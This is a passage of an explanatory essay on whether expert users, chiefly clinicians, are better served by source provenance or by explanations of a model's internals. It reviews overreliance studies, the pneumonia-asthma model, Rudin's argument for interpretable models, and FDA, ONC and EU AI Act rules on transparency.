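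The timing of the AI's advice may also matter. Some participants made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and others saw the AI's advice from the start. Among physicians given written explanations, seeing the advice first raised the share of "deferential" participants, who gave right answers only when the AI was right, by 19 percentage points.

That label is hard to interpret when applied to the physicians. A physician who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of diagnosing each case correctly would have a 78% chance of missing both of two cases the AI got wrong, and so could appear to defer to it. Once everyone had seen the same information, the order in which they saw it did not affect average accuracy.

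### Source passages or a written explanation?

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared sources with model-written explanations in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They recruited 80 people online and asked each to judge 20 claims as true or false. One claim was that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet had more than 13 moons. Some participants saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, while others saw an answer and a short explanation that GPT-3.5 had written from the same paragraphs.

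| What participants saw | All claims | GPT-3.5 right | GPT-3.5 wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% | Not compared |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.53 |
| Written explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.01 |

Overall accuracy was almost the same, and reading the explanation took less than half as long. But when GPT-3.5 was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who saw only the claim. Some found the explanation convincing because it quoted the paragraphs, even when the quotation or the reasoning was wrong.

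The explanation also included GPT-3.5's verdict, while the paragraphs came without one, so some of the overreliance may have come from seeing an answer at all rather than from the kind of explanation. The explanation was not a record of the model's internal computation.

To reduce overreliance, Si and colleagues tried showing people an argument that the claim was true beside an argument that it was false. They also tried showing the explanation with the source paragraphs, linked by citations. Both methods reduced overreliance, but neither made people more accurate than the source paragraphs alone did.

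More recent evidence also favors sources. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that sources made users less likely to rely on wrong answers and more likely to rely on right ones. According to the paper, broken links or poor sources would presumably not help. That matters because, in practice, citations often fail to support their claims.

The format of a written explanation can affect radiologists' accuracy. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports on a 2026 study in which radiologists did best when a language model set out its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses, a format doctors use every day, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. The more successful format looks like an account of the model's workings, although the written steps may not match its computation. The steps may have helped because radiologists can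 compare each one with the image.

### How accurate does the AI need to be?

Whether a more persuasive explanation is worth having depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose that, compared with another display, an explanation adds *g* points of accuracy when the AI is right and costs *c* points when it is wrong. If the AI is right in a share *p* of cases, the explanation is better overall when:

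p × g > (1 − p) × c

or, rearranged, when p is greater than c / (g + c). Applying this to three of the experiments gives very different thresholds:

| Comparison | Gain when AI is right | Loss when AI is wrong | AI must be right more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written explanation instead of prediction only (lay people, moles) | 4.8 | 6.5 | 58% of the time |
| Written explanation instead of Wikipedia paragraphs (lay people, claims) | 8 | 19 | 70% of the time |
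| Marked regions instead of a similar image (physicians, X-rays) | 7.5 | 2.5 | 25% of the time |

These thresholds are rough because several of the differences used to calculate them are uncertain. People would also probably behave differently if they learned that an AI was often wrong. The calculation treats all mistakes as equal, although missing a melanoma is much worse than having a harmless mole checked.

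Still, the calculation shows why a single average can be misleading. GPT-3.5 judged 78% of the claims correctly, which is close to the threshold, so the written explanations and the paragraphs led to nearly equal accuracy. If the model were right 95% of the time, the same pattern would favor the written explanations, but people would still do badly on the 5% it got wrong. A hospital that mainly wants experts to catch those rare errors should look at their accuracy when the AI is wrong rather than their overall accuracy.

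### Trust can rise without better decisions

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a review of 45 studies, reports that explanations could increase clinicians' trust but could also lead them to trust wrong recommendations. Researchers cannot tell these effects apart if they measure only trust.

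In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026), three physicians reviewed answers to 315 medical cases from OpenAI's o3 model, which could search the literature, use clinical calculators and analyze images. They compared these with answers from the same model without tools and from an older model, GPT-4o.

In one case, a woman had a racing heart and poorly controlled asthma. Without tools, the model recommended adenosine, the usual first treatment. With tools, it looked up a guideline, found that adenosine was unsafe for people with asthma, and recommended a different drug. A physician could check that guideline before giving either drug.

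The physicians preferred the reasoning of the model with tools in 265 of the 315 cases (84%). But a language model acting as a judge scored only about 110 of that model's 315 answers (35%) as correct. So in at least 155 cases, the physicians preferred reasoning that led to an answer the judge scored as wrong.

The study does not show that visible sources caused the extra trust, because turning on the tools both changed what the physicians could see and raised the number of correct answers from about 70 to 110. Showing physicians the same answers with and without the record of the searches would separate the two effects.

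Yan and colleagues counted the physicians as over-relying on a wrong answer from the model if they ranked it first out of three, which happened with 24% of the wrong answers. One answer had to come first even if all three were wrong. The physicians never treated a patient or gave a diagnosis of their own, so the study measured which answers they preferred, not how well they made decisions.

Some evidence comes from outside medicine. In *Understanding Provenance* (2026), 25 experts reviewed an AI's predictions of tax compliance risk in five cases. For each prediction, they saw the chain of evidence behind it, how much each item contributed, how credible the item's source was, and how uncertain the result was. The display therefore combined provenance with an explanation of the model's workings.

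The experts accepted 80% of the high-confidence correct predictions and 72% to 80% of the borderline or mixed ones. The paper calls this appropriate reliance, but with 25 people, the difference between 80% and 72% is two people. Everyone saw the full display, so the study can't show whether the experts would have done as well with less of it. Average trust was 3.38 out of 5, but that score doesn't measure how many wrong predictions they caught.

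### Do people read the sources?

A source can help only if someone reads it. For each claim in Si's experiment, the screen showed ten Wikipedia paragraphs, about 1,880 words in total. Participants spent an average of 2.53 minutes on each claim, including the time to decide. To read everything in that time, they would have had to read about 740 words a minute, roughly three times a normal reading speed, so most of them must have skimmed or stopped early.

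An expert using a cited answer usually also has to open each source, and the physicians who compared OpenEvidence with other models often left themselves little time to do so.

Citations may discourage checking. In 45% of the cases where physicians in Yan's study preferred the reasoning of the model with tools, they trusted it mainly because it cited the literature or a guideline. One of the criteria for ranking the answers was whether the physician would adopt the recommendation "without needing to extensively cross-reference literature". If a list of references makes doctors feel they don't need to check the sources, it increases their trust without helping them find errors.

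None of these studies measured how often professionals open a link during ordinary work and notice that the source does not support the claim. A hospital could test this by planting a few false citations in a safe training exercise, recording which links its pharmacists open, and counting how many errors they report.

### Knowing where the AI tends to fail

An expert can also decide when to rely on an AI by knowing how well it has done in similar cases. Fok and Weld compare this to a camera's automatic exposure, which usually works but can fail in snow. An experienced photographer sets the exposure manually in snow, without needing to know how the camera calculates it.

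Suppose a hospital reviews an AI's predictions for 1,000 patients. The AI was right for 85% of the 900 patients who were not on dialysis, but only 35% of the 100 who were. The hospital's doctors are right about 70% of the time in both groups.

| Policy | Correct decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Doctors always decide for themselves | 700 |
| Doctors always follow the AI | 800 |
| Doctors follow the AI except for dialysis patients | 835 |

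If the doctors knew only the AI's overall accuracy of 80%, they would have reason to always follow it. The breakdown lets them do better than either they or the AI could alone, without explaining any individual prediction. But the hospital needs enough past cases with known outcomes to find where the AI does poorly, and it may not have enough for a rare disease. The breakdown also wouldn't reveal a new fault, such as a unit conversion error introduced yesterday.

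This approach also changes what counts as good reliance. Fok and Weld would judge reliance by whether the expert followed the AI when it was more likely than she was to be right. They object to judging it by whether each prediction turned out to be right, because an expert can't know that in advance. In their example, two loan applicants have identical records, but only one repays. If outcomes are the test, a loan officer who follows the same advice for both has relied appropriately once and inappropriately once, although she had no way to tell the applicants apart.

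Relying on an AI appropriately doesn't guarantee good decisions either. In another of their examples, an AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations always let people tell when it is right. With its help, Avery's accuracy rises from 80% to 82% and Blake's from 50% to 55%. Both use the AI equally well, but Blake still makes more than twice as many mistakes as Avery.

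## When are sources enough, and when must someone inspect the model?

Sources are usually enough when an AI makes a claim, such as a drug dose, that an expert can check against independent evidence. When the output is a score or a forecast, accurate data can still lead to a bad prediction, so someone also needs to inspect the model. Ordinary testing would have missed a dangerous error in a pneumonia model from the 1990s, although some philosophers and doctors think thorough testing matters more than either kind of explanation.

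### Arguments for relying on sources

One argument is that experts can find errors only in material they know how to judge. They can judge evidence in their own field but not the weights of a neural network, so they will catch more errors if they see the evidence.

Some explanations of a model's workings are easier to read than some sources. Explaining a model to a pharmacist doesn't require showing the weights, which are the least readable account of it. A chart with a bar for each blood test also explains the model's workings, and doctors can object to it in medical terms, as one clinician did on recognizing that a hormone level made no sense as a predictor. Some sources, such as electrical recordings from the brain, are harder to read than that chart.

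Another argument for sources is that they offer a check independent of the model. A pharmacist can read a drug label without trusting the AI that cited it, but an explanation of the model's internals usually comes from more software, which she would also have to trust. Durán and Jongsma (2021) argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that a program that explains an opaque algorithm may be just as opaque.

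However, the label can confirm only the claim she is checking. The AI chose which documents to show her, and one correct dose doesn't establish that the system will follow the next revision of the guideline.

The third argument is that an AI citing good evidence meets the standard professionals set for each other, since lawyers justify their advice with rulings and doctors justify theirs with trials. *To explain or not to explain?* reports a similar argument, that health professionals care more about using information from trustworthy sources than about fully understanding how it was generated.

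But colleagues can also ask a doctor how she got from the evidence to her decision. In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) points out that people can agree on the facts behind a decision and still dispute the reasoning. A patient who is denied a transplant might accept every test result but object to how much her age counted against her, which a list of sources would not show.

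### Arguments against relying on sources

Many AI outputs aren't based on a document. When an AI reads an X-ray, its source is the X-ray itself, so a doctor who checks the source has to repeat the whole task. Provenance may therefore add little for images and sensor signals, and experts would need another kind of explanation.

*Re-focusing explainability in medicine* (Arbelaez Ossa, Starke and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of provenance that helps even here. One algorithm distinguished moles from melanomas very well, but only in good-quality photographs. A doctor who knows this can disregard its result on a blurry photograph, and understanding the mathematics would not change her decision. Another system assessed ovarian cysts from images alone, so a gynecologist would know that it had not used the patient's age, menopausal status or family history. Such facts help a doctor decide when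 to doubt an output, but they do not show whether the AI has interpreted a clear image correctly.

A cited source can also hide the real reason for a recommendation. Choosing a treatment depends on values as well as evidence, but a citation shows only the evidence, so a patient may accept a value judgment without knowing it. *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) describes a patient whose doctor uses an opaque system that recommends chemotherapy. Neither of them can find out whether the recommendation reflects a particular view about pain or length of life, and they could not learn this from a link to a trial in which the drug extended patients' lives.

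Durán and Jongsma want such systems to give patients more choice by ranking several suitable treatments, with the risks and side effects of each. The doctor then has to explain the treatments, but not the algorithm. This works as long as the list includes the treatment the patient would have wanted.

Another weakness of sources is that an answer can cite them selectively, for example by correctly citing only the trials that favor a drug. Inspecting the model is a poor remedy, because even a perfect account of its workings would not include trials the model never retrieved.

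Finally, a source can prevent a mistake only if someone has time to read it before acting, and an emergency team may have only seconds. *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts* (Simkute, 2024) proposes designing explanations around the user's expertise, the level of risk and the time available. In an emergency department, that could mean checking a dosing protocol's sources in advance and displaying only what varies between patients, such as the age of a blood sample. Explanations of the model's workings also take time to read, and the more detailed ones take far longer than a drug label.

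### The pneumonia model and asthma

In the mid-1990s, researchers tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, a 2015 paper by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes the results.

One of the programs learned readable rules, including a rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because doctors usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatic patients the care that lowered their risk.

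Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, a neural network had an *AUC* of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. The researchers were sure that the networks had learned the asthma pattern too.

The researchers knew how to repair that error, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for instance, a network might have learned that pregnancy was protective. They therefore chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single weight that they could change.

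Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, with a more flexible model that people can still read. It adds up a separate contribution from each input and from a few pairs of inputs:

total = baseline + f(age) + f(asthma) + … + f(age and cancer) + …

Each f is a graph a doctor can look at, and the total converts to a probability the same way as the ward alarm's z. The baseline is about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk of death. Suppose asthma contributes −0.5 and a patient's other contributions cancel out. The total is then −2.7 and her risk is 6%. If the hospital admits patients whose risk is above 8%, she goes home. Setting the asthma contribution to zero brings her risk back to 10%, and the hospital admits her.

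The readable model had an AUC of 0.857, the highest of the five methods compared. It also predicted a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, perhaps because they too got earlier or more aggressive care. The researchers in the 1990s had missed both problems, although they had readable models.

### Who could have found the error?

Different kinds of information would have revealed different parts of the problem:

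| What someone looks at | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Data lineage for one patient | Nothing wrong, because the patient does have asthma |
| List of the model's 46 inputs | A warning sign, because none of them records treatment |
| Death rates in the training data | Asthmatic patients died less often, if anyone thinks to compare them |
| The model's graph for asthma | Asthma lowers the predicted risk |
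| How hospitals treated asthmatic patients | Why they died less often |

The model's internals point most directly to the error. In a talk, Caruana (2017) called the readability of the rules the key to discovering it. But the graph does not show why asthma appears protective. Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues use this case to argue that explaining the mathematics is not enough, because understanding the prediction required knowing where the data came from and how doctors had treated the patients. Both points are right, because the history of the data explained an error that the model's internals had exposed.

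A doctor treating an asthmatic patient might notice the odd contribution on a chart and admit the patient anyway. That would protect one patient, but the doctor could not repair the model. A data scientist who could repair it might mistake the pattern for a discovery. Clinicians and developers have the best chance of catching such errors if they go through the whole model together before anyone uses it.

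### Rudin's case for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should not depend on explanations of opaque models. She argues that a separate explanation can never match such a model completely, because if it did, people could use the explanation and discard the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

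An explanation can be misleading even if it nearly always matches the model's predictions. Suppose a model predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested again, using only age and criminal record. Both are correlated with race in the data that Rudin discusses, so a rule based on race could reproduce many of the predictions. A judge who saw that rule would wrongly conclude that the model used race.

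*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the debate, includes a reply to the claim that simplified explanations are too superficial. The reply is that the ideal gas law simplifies how gases behave, yet helps people understand them. That is true, but engineers know roughly when the gas law stops working, while radiologists rarely know when a heat map is failing.

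Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models are less accurate. She finds that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well when the inputs are meaningful facts, such as age or a test result. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Readable results helped her team find problems in the data, and fixing those problems improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

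Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk of rearrest. It takes more than 130 factors. Rudin compares it with a model that predicts an arrest within two years for anyone who meets one of three conditions:

- a man aged 18 to 20
- a person aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses
- a person with more than three prior offenses

On data from one Florida county, the two models were about equally accurate. The shorter model is also much easier to check. If clerks mistype 1% of entries and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one error is 73% for 130 entries (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) and 3% for three. A defense lawyer could compare a client's age, sex and number of offenses with the court record in a few minutes, so provenance is also more useful when the model is simple.

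Rudin suggests a rule forbidding opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. A milder version would only require companies to report how well readable models perform on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a stricter version, in which anyone deploying an opaque model must first prove that no readable model is similarly accurate, a test few opaque models would pass.

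Her case is strongest for risk scores based on a modest number of facts. It is weaker for images and much weaker for written answers, since nobody has a short set of rules that can do what a modern language model does. Durán and Jongsma ask whether insisting on readable models would defeat the purpose of using AI.

Some hidden errors can be found without a readable model. Rudin discusses a neural network that relied on the word "portable" printed on X-rays, which indicated the type of machine. She accepts that even an explanation of the opaque model would have revealed this.

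### Is a good track record enough?

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that accuracy matters more than explanation. As Buijsman recounts, London observed that doctors have often used treatments without knowing why they work, and he saw no reason to hold AI to a higher standard. For example, doctors relied on general anesthesia for many years before they knew how it caused unconsciousness. Choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to explain could leave diseases undiagnosed. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard note in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* that some authors call this preference for explainable models a "lethal prejudice".

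Durán and Jongsma defend a related view, called *computational reliabilism*. A doctor may trust a system that calculates chemotherapy doses if it has a reliable record of producing correct ones. They list four grounds for calling a system reliable:

- developers have compared its results with known solutions and real data
- its results don't depend on quirks of the model
- similar systems have a good history of use
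- experts have assessed it

They think someone who trusts a result must still decide what to do about it. If a reliable system warns that a premature baby may develop a dangerous infection, two doctors who both put safety first might respond differently. One might give antibiotics at once, while the other might wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects.

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) are skeptical of explanations for a different reason. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) summarizes their view that explanation methods can help people understand a model's general behavior but not its output for one patient. Users often cannot tell whether an individual explanation is sensible, so they fall back on intuition.

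The pneumonia case is a problem for anyone who would rely on testing. Developers normally test a model on patients kept out of its training data, but those patients came from the same hospitals, where asthmatics also went to intensive care. A model that treated asthma as protective would therefore have scored better on the test.

A defender of testing can reply that this was the wrong test. *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022), a set of slides, describes the same model as good for health insurers, who want to predict what will happen to patients under normal care, but in need of repair before doctors use it to choose that care. So developers should test a model for the specific decision it will support.

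That advice is good but hard to follow here, because the direct test would be to send asthmatic patients home and count the deaths, which no hospital could ethically do. Reading the model exposes the danger without risking anyone's life.

An algorithm can also become less reliable over time. Véliz and colleagues imagine one that correctly treats living near a toxic factory as a sign of more serious cancer. If the factory later closes and the extra risk disappears, the algorithm may overestimate how serious local patients' cancers are, and some patients may have unnecessary surgery. The patients' addresses would be accurate, so data lineage would not reveal the problem, but a local doctor who saw that the address was raising the score might spot it. Véliz and colleagues, however, think only randomized trials would reveal the overtreatment, so the example supports better testing as much as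 it supports explanations.

Cinà and colleagues argue that developers should always test their models, and that explanations can complement testing by helping them discard an implausible model before an expensive trial. They also think Ghassemi's objection applies mainly to images. A highlighted patch may cover a kidney without showing that the model recognized a kidney, whereas "glucose" in a patient's record has a clear meaning that a doctor can assess.

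Buijsman objects that an accurate AI does not guarantee accurate decisions. He cites an experiment in which 181 recruiters did worse with an AI that was right 85% of the time than with one that was right 75% of the time, apparently because they made less effort. This shows that hospitals should test doctors and the AI together, but not that explanations would solve the problem. Buijsman acknowledges that common explanation methods have done little to improve decisions.

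Accuracy may also be insufficient when a hospital has to decide who gets scarce treatment. *"Just" accuracy?* argues that a fair procedure requires an explanation in such cases. But *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, a review of the arguments, describes a case for lower standards in regions with few specialists, where an unexplained diagnosis may be the only one available.

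### Sources for users, internals for developers

One way to settle the dispute is to show doctors the sources and data behind an output, and have developers and auditors examine the model. The argument is that an explanation written for a computer scientist offers little to a doctor, who usually could not repair the model anyway. Ghassemi has taken a similar position on explanations of a model's workings. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report on one of her talks, recommends using explanations to audit and monitor AI systems for flaws and biases. Many companies already do something similar. A survey cited in *Interpretable Machine Learning* found that organizations often use explanations internally to find faults and don't show them to users.

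But users then have to trust an inspection they cannot see. Durán and Jongsma note that doctors already take responsibility for using MRI scanners they don't fully understand. However, a hospital can check a scanner by scanning an object whose contents it knows, and it has no such object for checking a prediction about a patient's future. Rudin notes that companies profit from opaque models without necessarily being responsible for individual predictions, so they have less reason to look hard for mistakes.

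Publishing a record of the inspection would help, since it would in effect be provenance for the model itself. It could list the inspectors, the version they examined, the problems they found and the changes that followed. For the pneumonia model, an entry might read, "Asthma appeared to lower risk because of intensive care; contribution set to zero." A lung specialist could judge that entry without reading any code, and might ask whether anyone had checked chest pain. But the record would not include what the inspectors missed, and a company could leave out embarrassing findings unless someone independent wrote it.

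The division also shouldn't be too strict, because developers need help from people who know the field. Cinà and colleagues suggest that doctors who notice a strange reason for one patient's score can report it, which may lead developers to a fault affecting many patients. Doctors can do this only if they see at least a simple explanation of how the model works, not just sources.

### Giving the AI a different job

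Buijsman proposes changing what the AI does so that people can explain the final decision without explaining the AI. He gives three examples:

- A sepsis system suggests possible diagnoses and further tests. The doctor makes the diagnosis from the test results, which she understands.
- In a breast cancer screening trial, one radiologist and an AI read each scan independently, and a patient has further tests if either finds something suspicious.
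- An insurer's AI approves claims that score highly. An employee decides the rest without seeing any AI advice, so a person can explain every rejection.

These arrangements reduce the need for explanations but do not remove it. If the sepsis system never suggests the right test, the doctor can explain her decision honestly and completely and still miss the disease. Buijsman's proposal assumes that doctors keep the skill to choose tests themselves.

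The insurer's arrangement would have made the pneumonia model much safer. The hospital could have used it only to admit patients with high scores, leaving doctors to assess everyone else without seeing a score. An asthmatic patient with a falsely low score would then have reached a doctor who knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous. But the hospital would have lost most of the model's benefit, because it wanted to identify patients who could safely go home.

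## What do regulators require expert users to be shown?

Few rules entitle expert users to an explanation of a specific output. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes closest. It advises showing clinicians the inputs, data and reasoning behind a recommendation, but this advice isn't binding and applies only to software whose makers don't want it regulated as a medical device. A US rule on background information about predictive tools ends on December 28, 2026. The EU's main requirements start in December 2027 or later, and its clearest rights to an explanation belong to the person a decision affects.

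| Regime | What it asks for | Who receives it | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on decision support | Provenance, evidence of performance and a summary of the reasoning | Clinicians | No, but the law it interprets does |
| US source attributes | Provenance of the model and evidence of performance | Selected users of certified records software | Only for certified products, until December 28, 2026 |
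| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Mainly evidence of performance and limits, with some provenance and help interpreting outputs | Organizations using the AI and the staff who oversee it | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The AI's role in a decision and the decision's main elements | The person affected | Yes, but perhaps with little effect before December 2027 |
| EU data protection law | How an automated decision used personal data | The person affected | Yes |
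| European aviation agency's concept paper | Different explanations for different roles | Crews and controllers; separately, developers and investigators | No |

### Which software escapes device regulation

The 21st Century Cures Act, a US law from 2016, excludes some software from the definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on January 29, explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. Software has to meet four criteria:

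1. It does not analyze medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or sensors.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as laboratory results or guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

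The criteria come from the law, but the advice on how to meet them is not binding. A developer can take another approach if it still lets clinicians review the basis for the software's recommendations. Software that fails a criterion can still be sold, but it counts as a medical device, and the FDA may have to clear or approve it first.

The first criterion rules out software that reads X-rays, however well it explains its output. It also treats a single measurement differently from a stream of them. A blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, while readings from a continuous glucose monitor are a pattern. The FDA accepts that the two lie on a continuum. Most doctors cannot read raw sensor signals, so this criterion roughly matches what they could check for themselves.

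Under the third criterion, software should normally offer a list of options instead of a single instruction. The FDA relaxed this in January 2026, saying it will not enforce device requirements for software that offers a single option if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The law firm Covington points out that the FDA did not explain in the guidance how a developer should decide when only one option is appropriate.

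### What clinicians should be able to review

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labeling give clinicians:

- the intended use, users and patients
- the inputs, with plain-language instructions on how to obtain them, why they are relevant and how good the data must be
- a plain-language summary of the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies
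- relevant facts about the patient, including any missing, corrupted or unexpected values

Most of what regulators require concerns where the software's information comes from and how well the software performs. The description of the data should let a doctor judge whether they represent her patients, and the validation results should show her where the software is untested or unreliable. She should be able to identify the sources, for example from a guideline's date or version. The FDA wants developers to provide background on the sources even if the software is proprietary.

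In its guidance, the FDA also asks for a modest explanation of the model's workings. Clinicians should be able to see how the software applied its logic to the patient, such as which guideline criteria the patient met. It does not ask for a neural network's weights or a diagram of its features.

Two of the agency's examples show how a poor explanation can turn software into a medical device. The first suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. It is not for urgent decisions, and its labeling describes its purpose and users. It still fails the fourth criterion, for three reasons:

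- It does not adequately disclose which information it takes from the patient's record or the radiologist's report.
- It does not describe how the cases varied by site, breast density or ethnicity, or whether the developer used separate data for testing.
- It does not identify the main variables behind its recommendations.

The second example is a tool that ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies. It fails because clinicians can't read the full study reports or find out which studies best match the patient, although they can see which facts about the patient it uses. A similar tool for chemotherapy passes because it identifies the full reports, summarizes the strength of each study and points out the closest matches.

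In the guidance, the FDA warns against information overload and recommends showing the most important details first, with more available as appropriate. Developers may sometimes need to test whether clinicians can use the information, but the FDA does not ask them to show that clinicians catch more wrong recommendations. A tool with good links could meet the fourth criterion even if clinicians rarely open them.

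It is also unclear how the criteria apply to chatbots. The FDA mentions AI as one possible method but doesn't explain how a system that writes a new answer each time could meet the criteria. Covington went further, saying that an almost identical version of the guidance from January 6 didn't address AI.

### Why urgent uses are excluded

Software for urgent decisions cannot meet the fourth criterion, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA is concerned about *automation bias*, people's tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. A clinician may follow wrong advice, or fail to act because the software didn't prompt her. The agency expects both mistakes to be more common under time pressure.

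The FDA used to consider urgency under the third criterion and now considers it under the fourth, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two FDA officials (Faruq and Deoras, 2026). The change has little practical effect because urgent software already counted as a device and still does.

The guidance does not define "time-critical". One of its examples is software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart attacks and similar events from factors such as weight, smoking and blood pressure. The FDA does not intend to regulate that software, but it would regulate a version that predicted an event in the next 24 hours. The FDA also treats software that predicts hospitalization for heart failure as time-critical, without specifying how far ahead the prediction applies. A developer whose tool predicts an event in the next week would have to guess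 whether the FDA would regulate it.

### Two invented products

Suppose that a company sells software to help kidney clinics choose blood pressure drugs. For one patient, the doctor sees this:

| Item | Display |
|---|---|
| Options | Amlodipine now; ramipril if a new potassium test is 5.0 mmol/L or lower |
| Patient's data | Potassium 5.3 mmol/L, measured six weeks ago |
| Missing data | No urine protein result on record |
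| Source | Kidney guideline, March 2026 version, with a link to the relevant section |
| Reasoning | Potassium is above the guideline's limit for starting ramipril |
| Testing | Matched specialists' choices in 460 of 500 cases; only 12 patients were over 85 |

The software uses individual test results, offers options and leaves time for review, so it would probably escape device regulation if its labeling also described its intended use and how its developers built it. The display helps the doctor find mistakes. She can repeat the old potassium test, order the missing urine test, or be more cautious with a 90-year-old patient.

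If the company hid the guideline, the software would fail the fourth criterion, like the depression tool. If the software also measured the kidneys on an ultrasound scan, it would fail the first criterion, even if its display stayed the same.

The second product, the ward alarm described earlier, estimates a patient's risk of collapse over the next few hours and is almost certainly a device. The FDA lists an alarm for sepsis or stroke as an example of a device. That alarm fails the third criterion because it gives a specific diagnosis or directive, and the fourth because it supports urgent decisions. The ward alarm would still be a device if the company added the age of the lactate result and a chart of every input's contribution. If it analyzed hourly heart rate readings, it would fail the first criterion too.

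Explaining why each input is relevant, as the guidance recommends, might have exposed the alarm's main fault, because a developer would have struggled to justify counting infusion pumps. But that recommendation is for developers who want to keep their software outside device regulation, and the guidance does not set out what a regulated alarm must show the doctor. Scrutiny by the regulator may protect patients better than an explanation that nobody has time to read, but the doctor won't learn from it that tonight's lactate result is 14 hours old.

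### The US rule on source attributes

A separate US rule covers predictive tools in electronic health records. Since January 2025, it has required developers of certified records software that offers such tools to make 31 *source attributes* available to users. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these include who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data, how well it performs and how the developer will maintain it.

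Such a list is often called a model card, and it resembles the datasheets that researchers use to document training data. It describes the tool as a whole, not the data or reasoning behind one patient's score.

Although certification is voluntary, the rule has wide reach because more than 96% of US hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Some doctors may not see the information, however, because developers have to provide it only to "a limited set of identified users", as Healthcare Dive reported when the government adopted the rule.

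The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification program, released a rule called HTI-5 on October 26, 2026. According to *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026), from December 28 developers will no longer have to display source attributes or keep them up to date. They will also no longer have to meet the program's risk management requirements for predictive tools. The $1.55 billion in the title is the estimated saving from the whole rule.

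ONC proposed removing 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria, according to the law firm Reed Smith. The final rule removes only 14, but it drops the model cards, as proposed.

Nonalgorithmic lists ONC's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and a federal rule against discrimination. Most people who commented on the proposal opposed it. Some argued that the cards were mainly for the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software.

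That objection is convincing. A doctor on a night shift has little use for a description of the training data, but a committee deciding whether to buy a sepsis alarm can use one. Low readership at the bedside shows that the cards were a poor tool for individual decisions, but they may still have been useful for choosing software.

ONC's argument that the FDA can take over is only partly right. A tool that stays outside device regulation has to let clinicians review the basis for its recommendations, and the FDA recommends disclosing information for this purpose that overlaps with the source attributes. But this recommendation is not binding, and the FDA does not review such tools before sale. Hospitals can still demand the 31 attributes in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic suggests, although a small hospital may have little bargaining power.

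Nonalgorithmic also recommends that hospitals record how often staff override a tool. Its example is a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. That means clinicians approved 58% of the requests that the AI had not. Some of those may have been difficult cases that the AI was right to pass to a person, so the figure is not an error rate. It still gives a hospital a reason to look more closely, which a description of the model might not.

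### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, puts its strictest requirements on *high-risk* systems. These include systems for purposes the Act lists, such as assessing people's credit or deciding which emergency patients to treat first. They also include AI in products that already need an independent safety assessment, including many medical devices.

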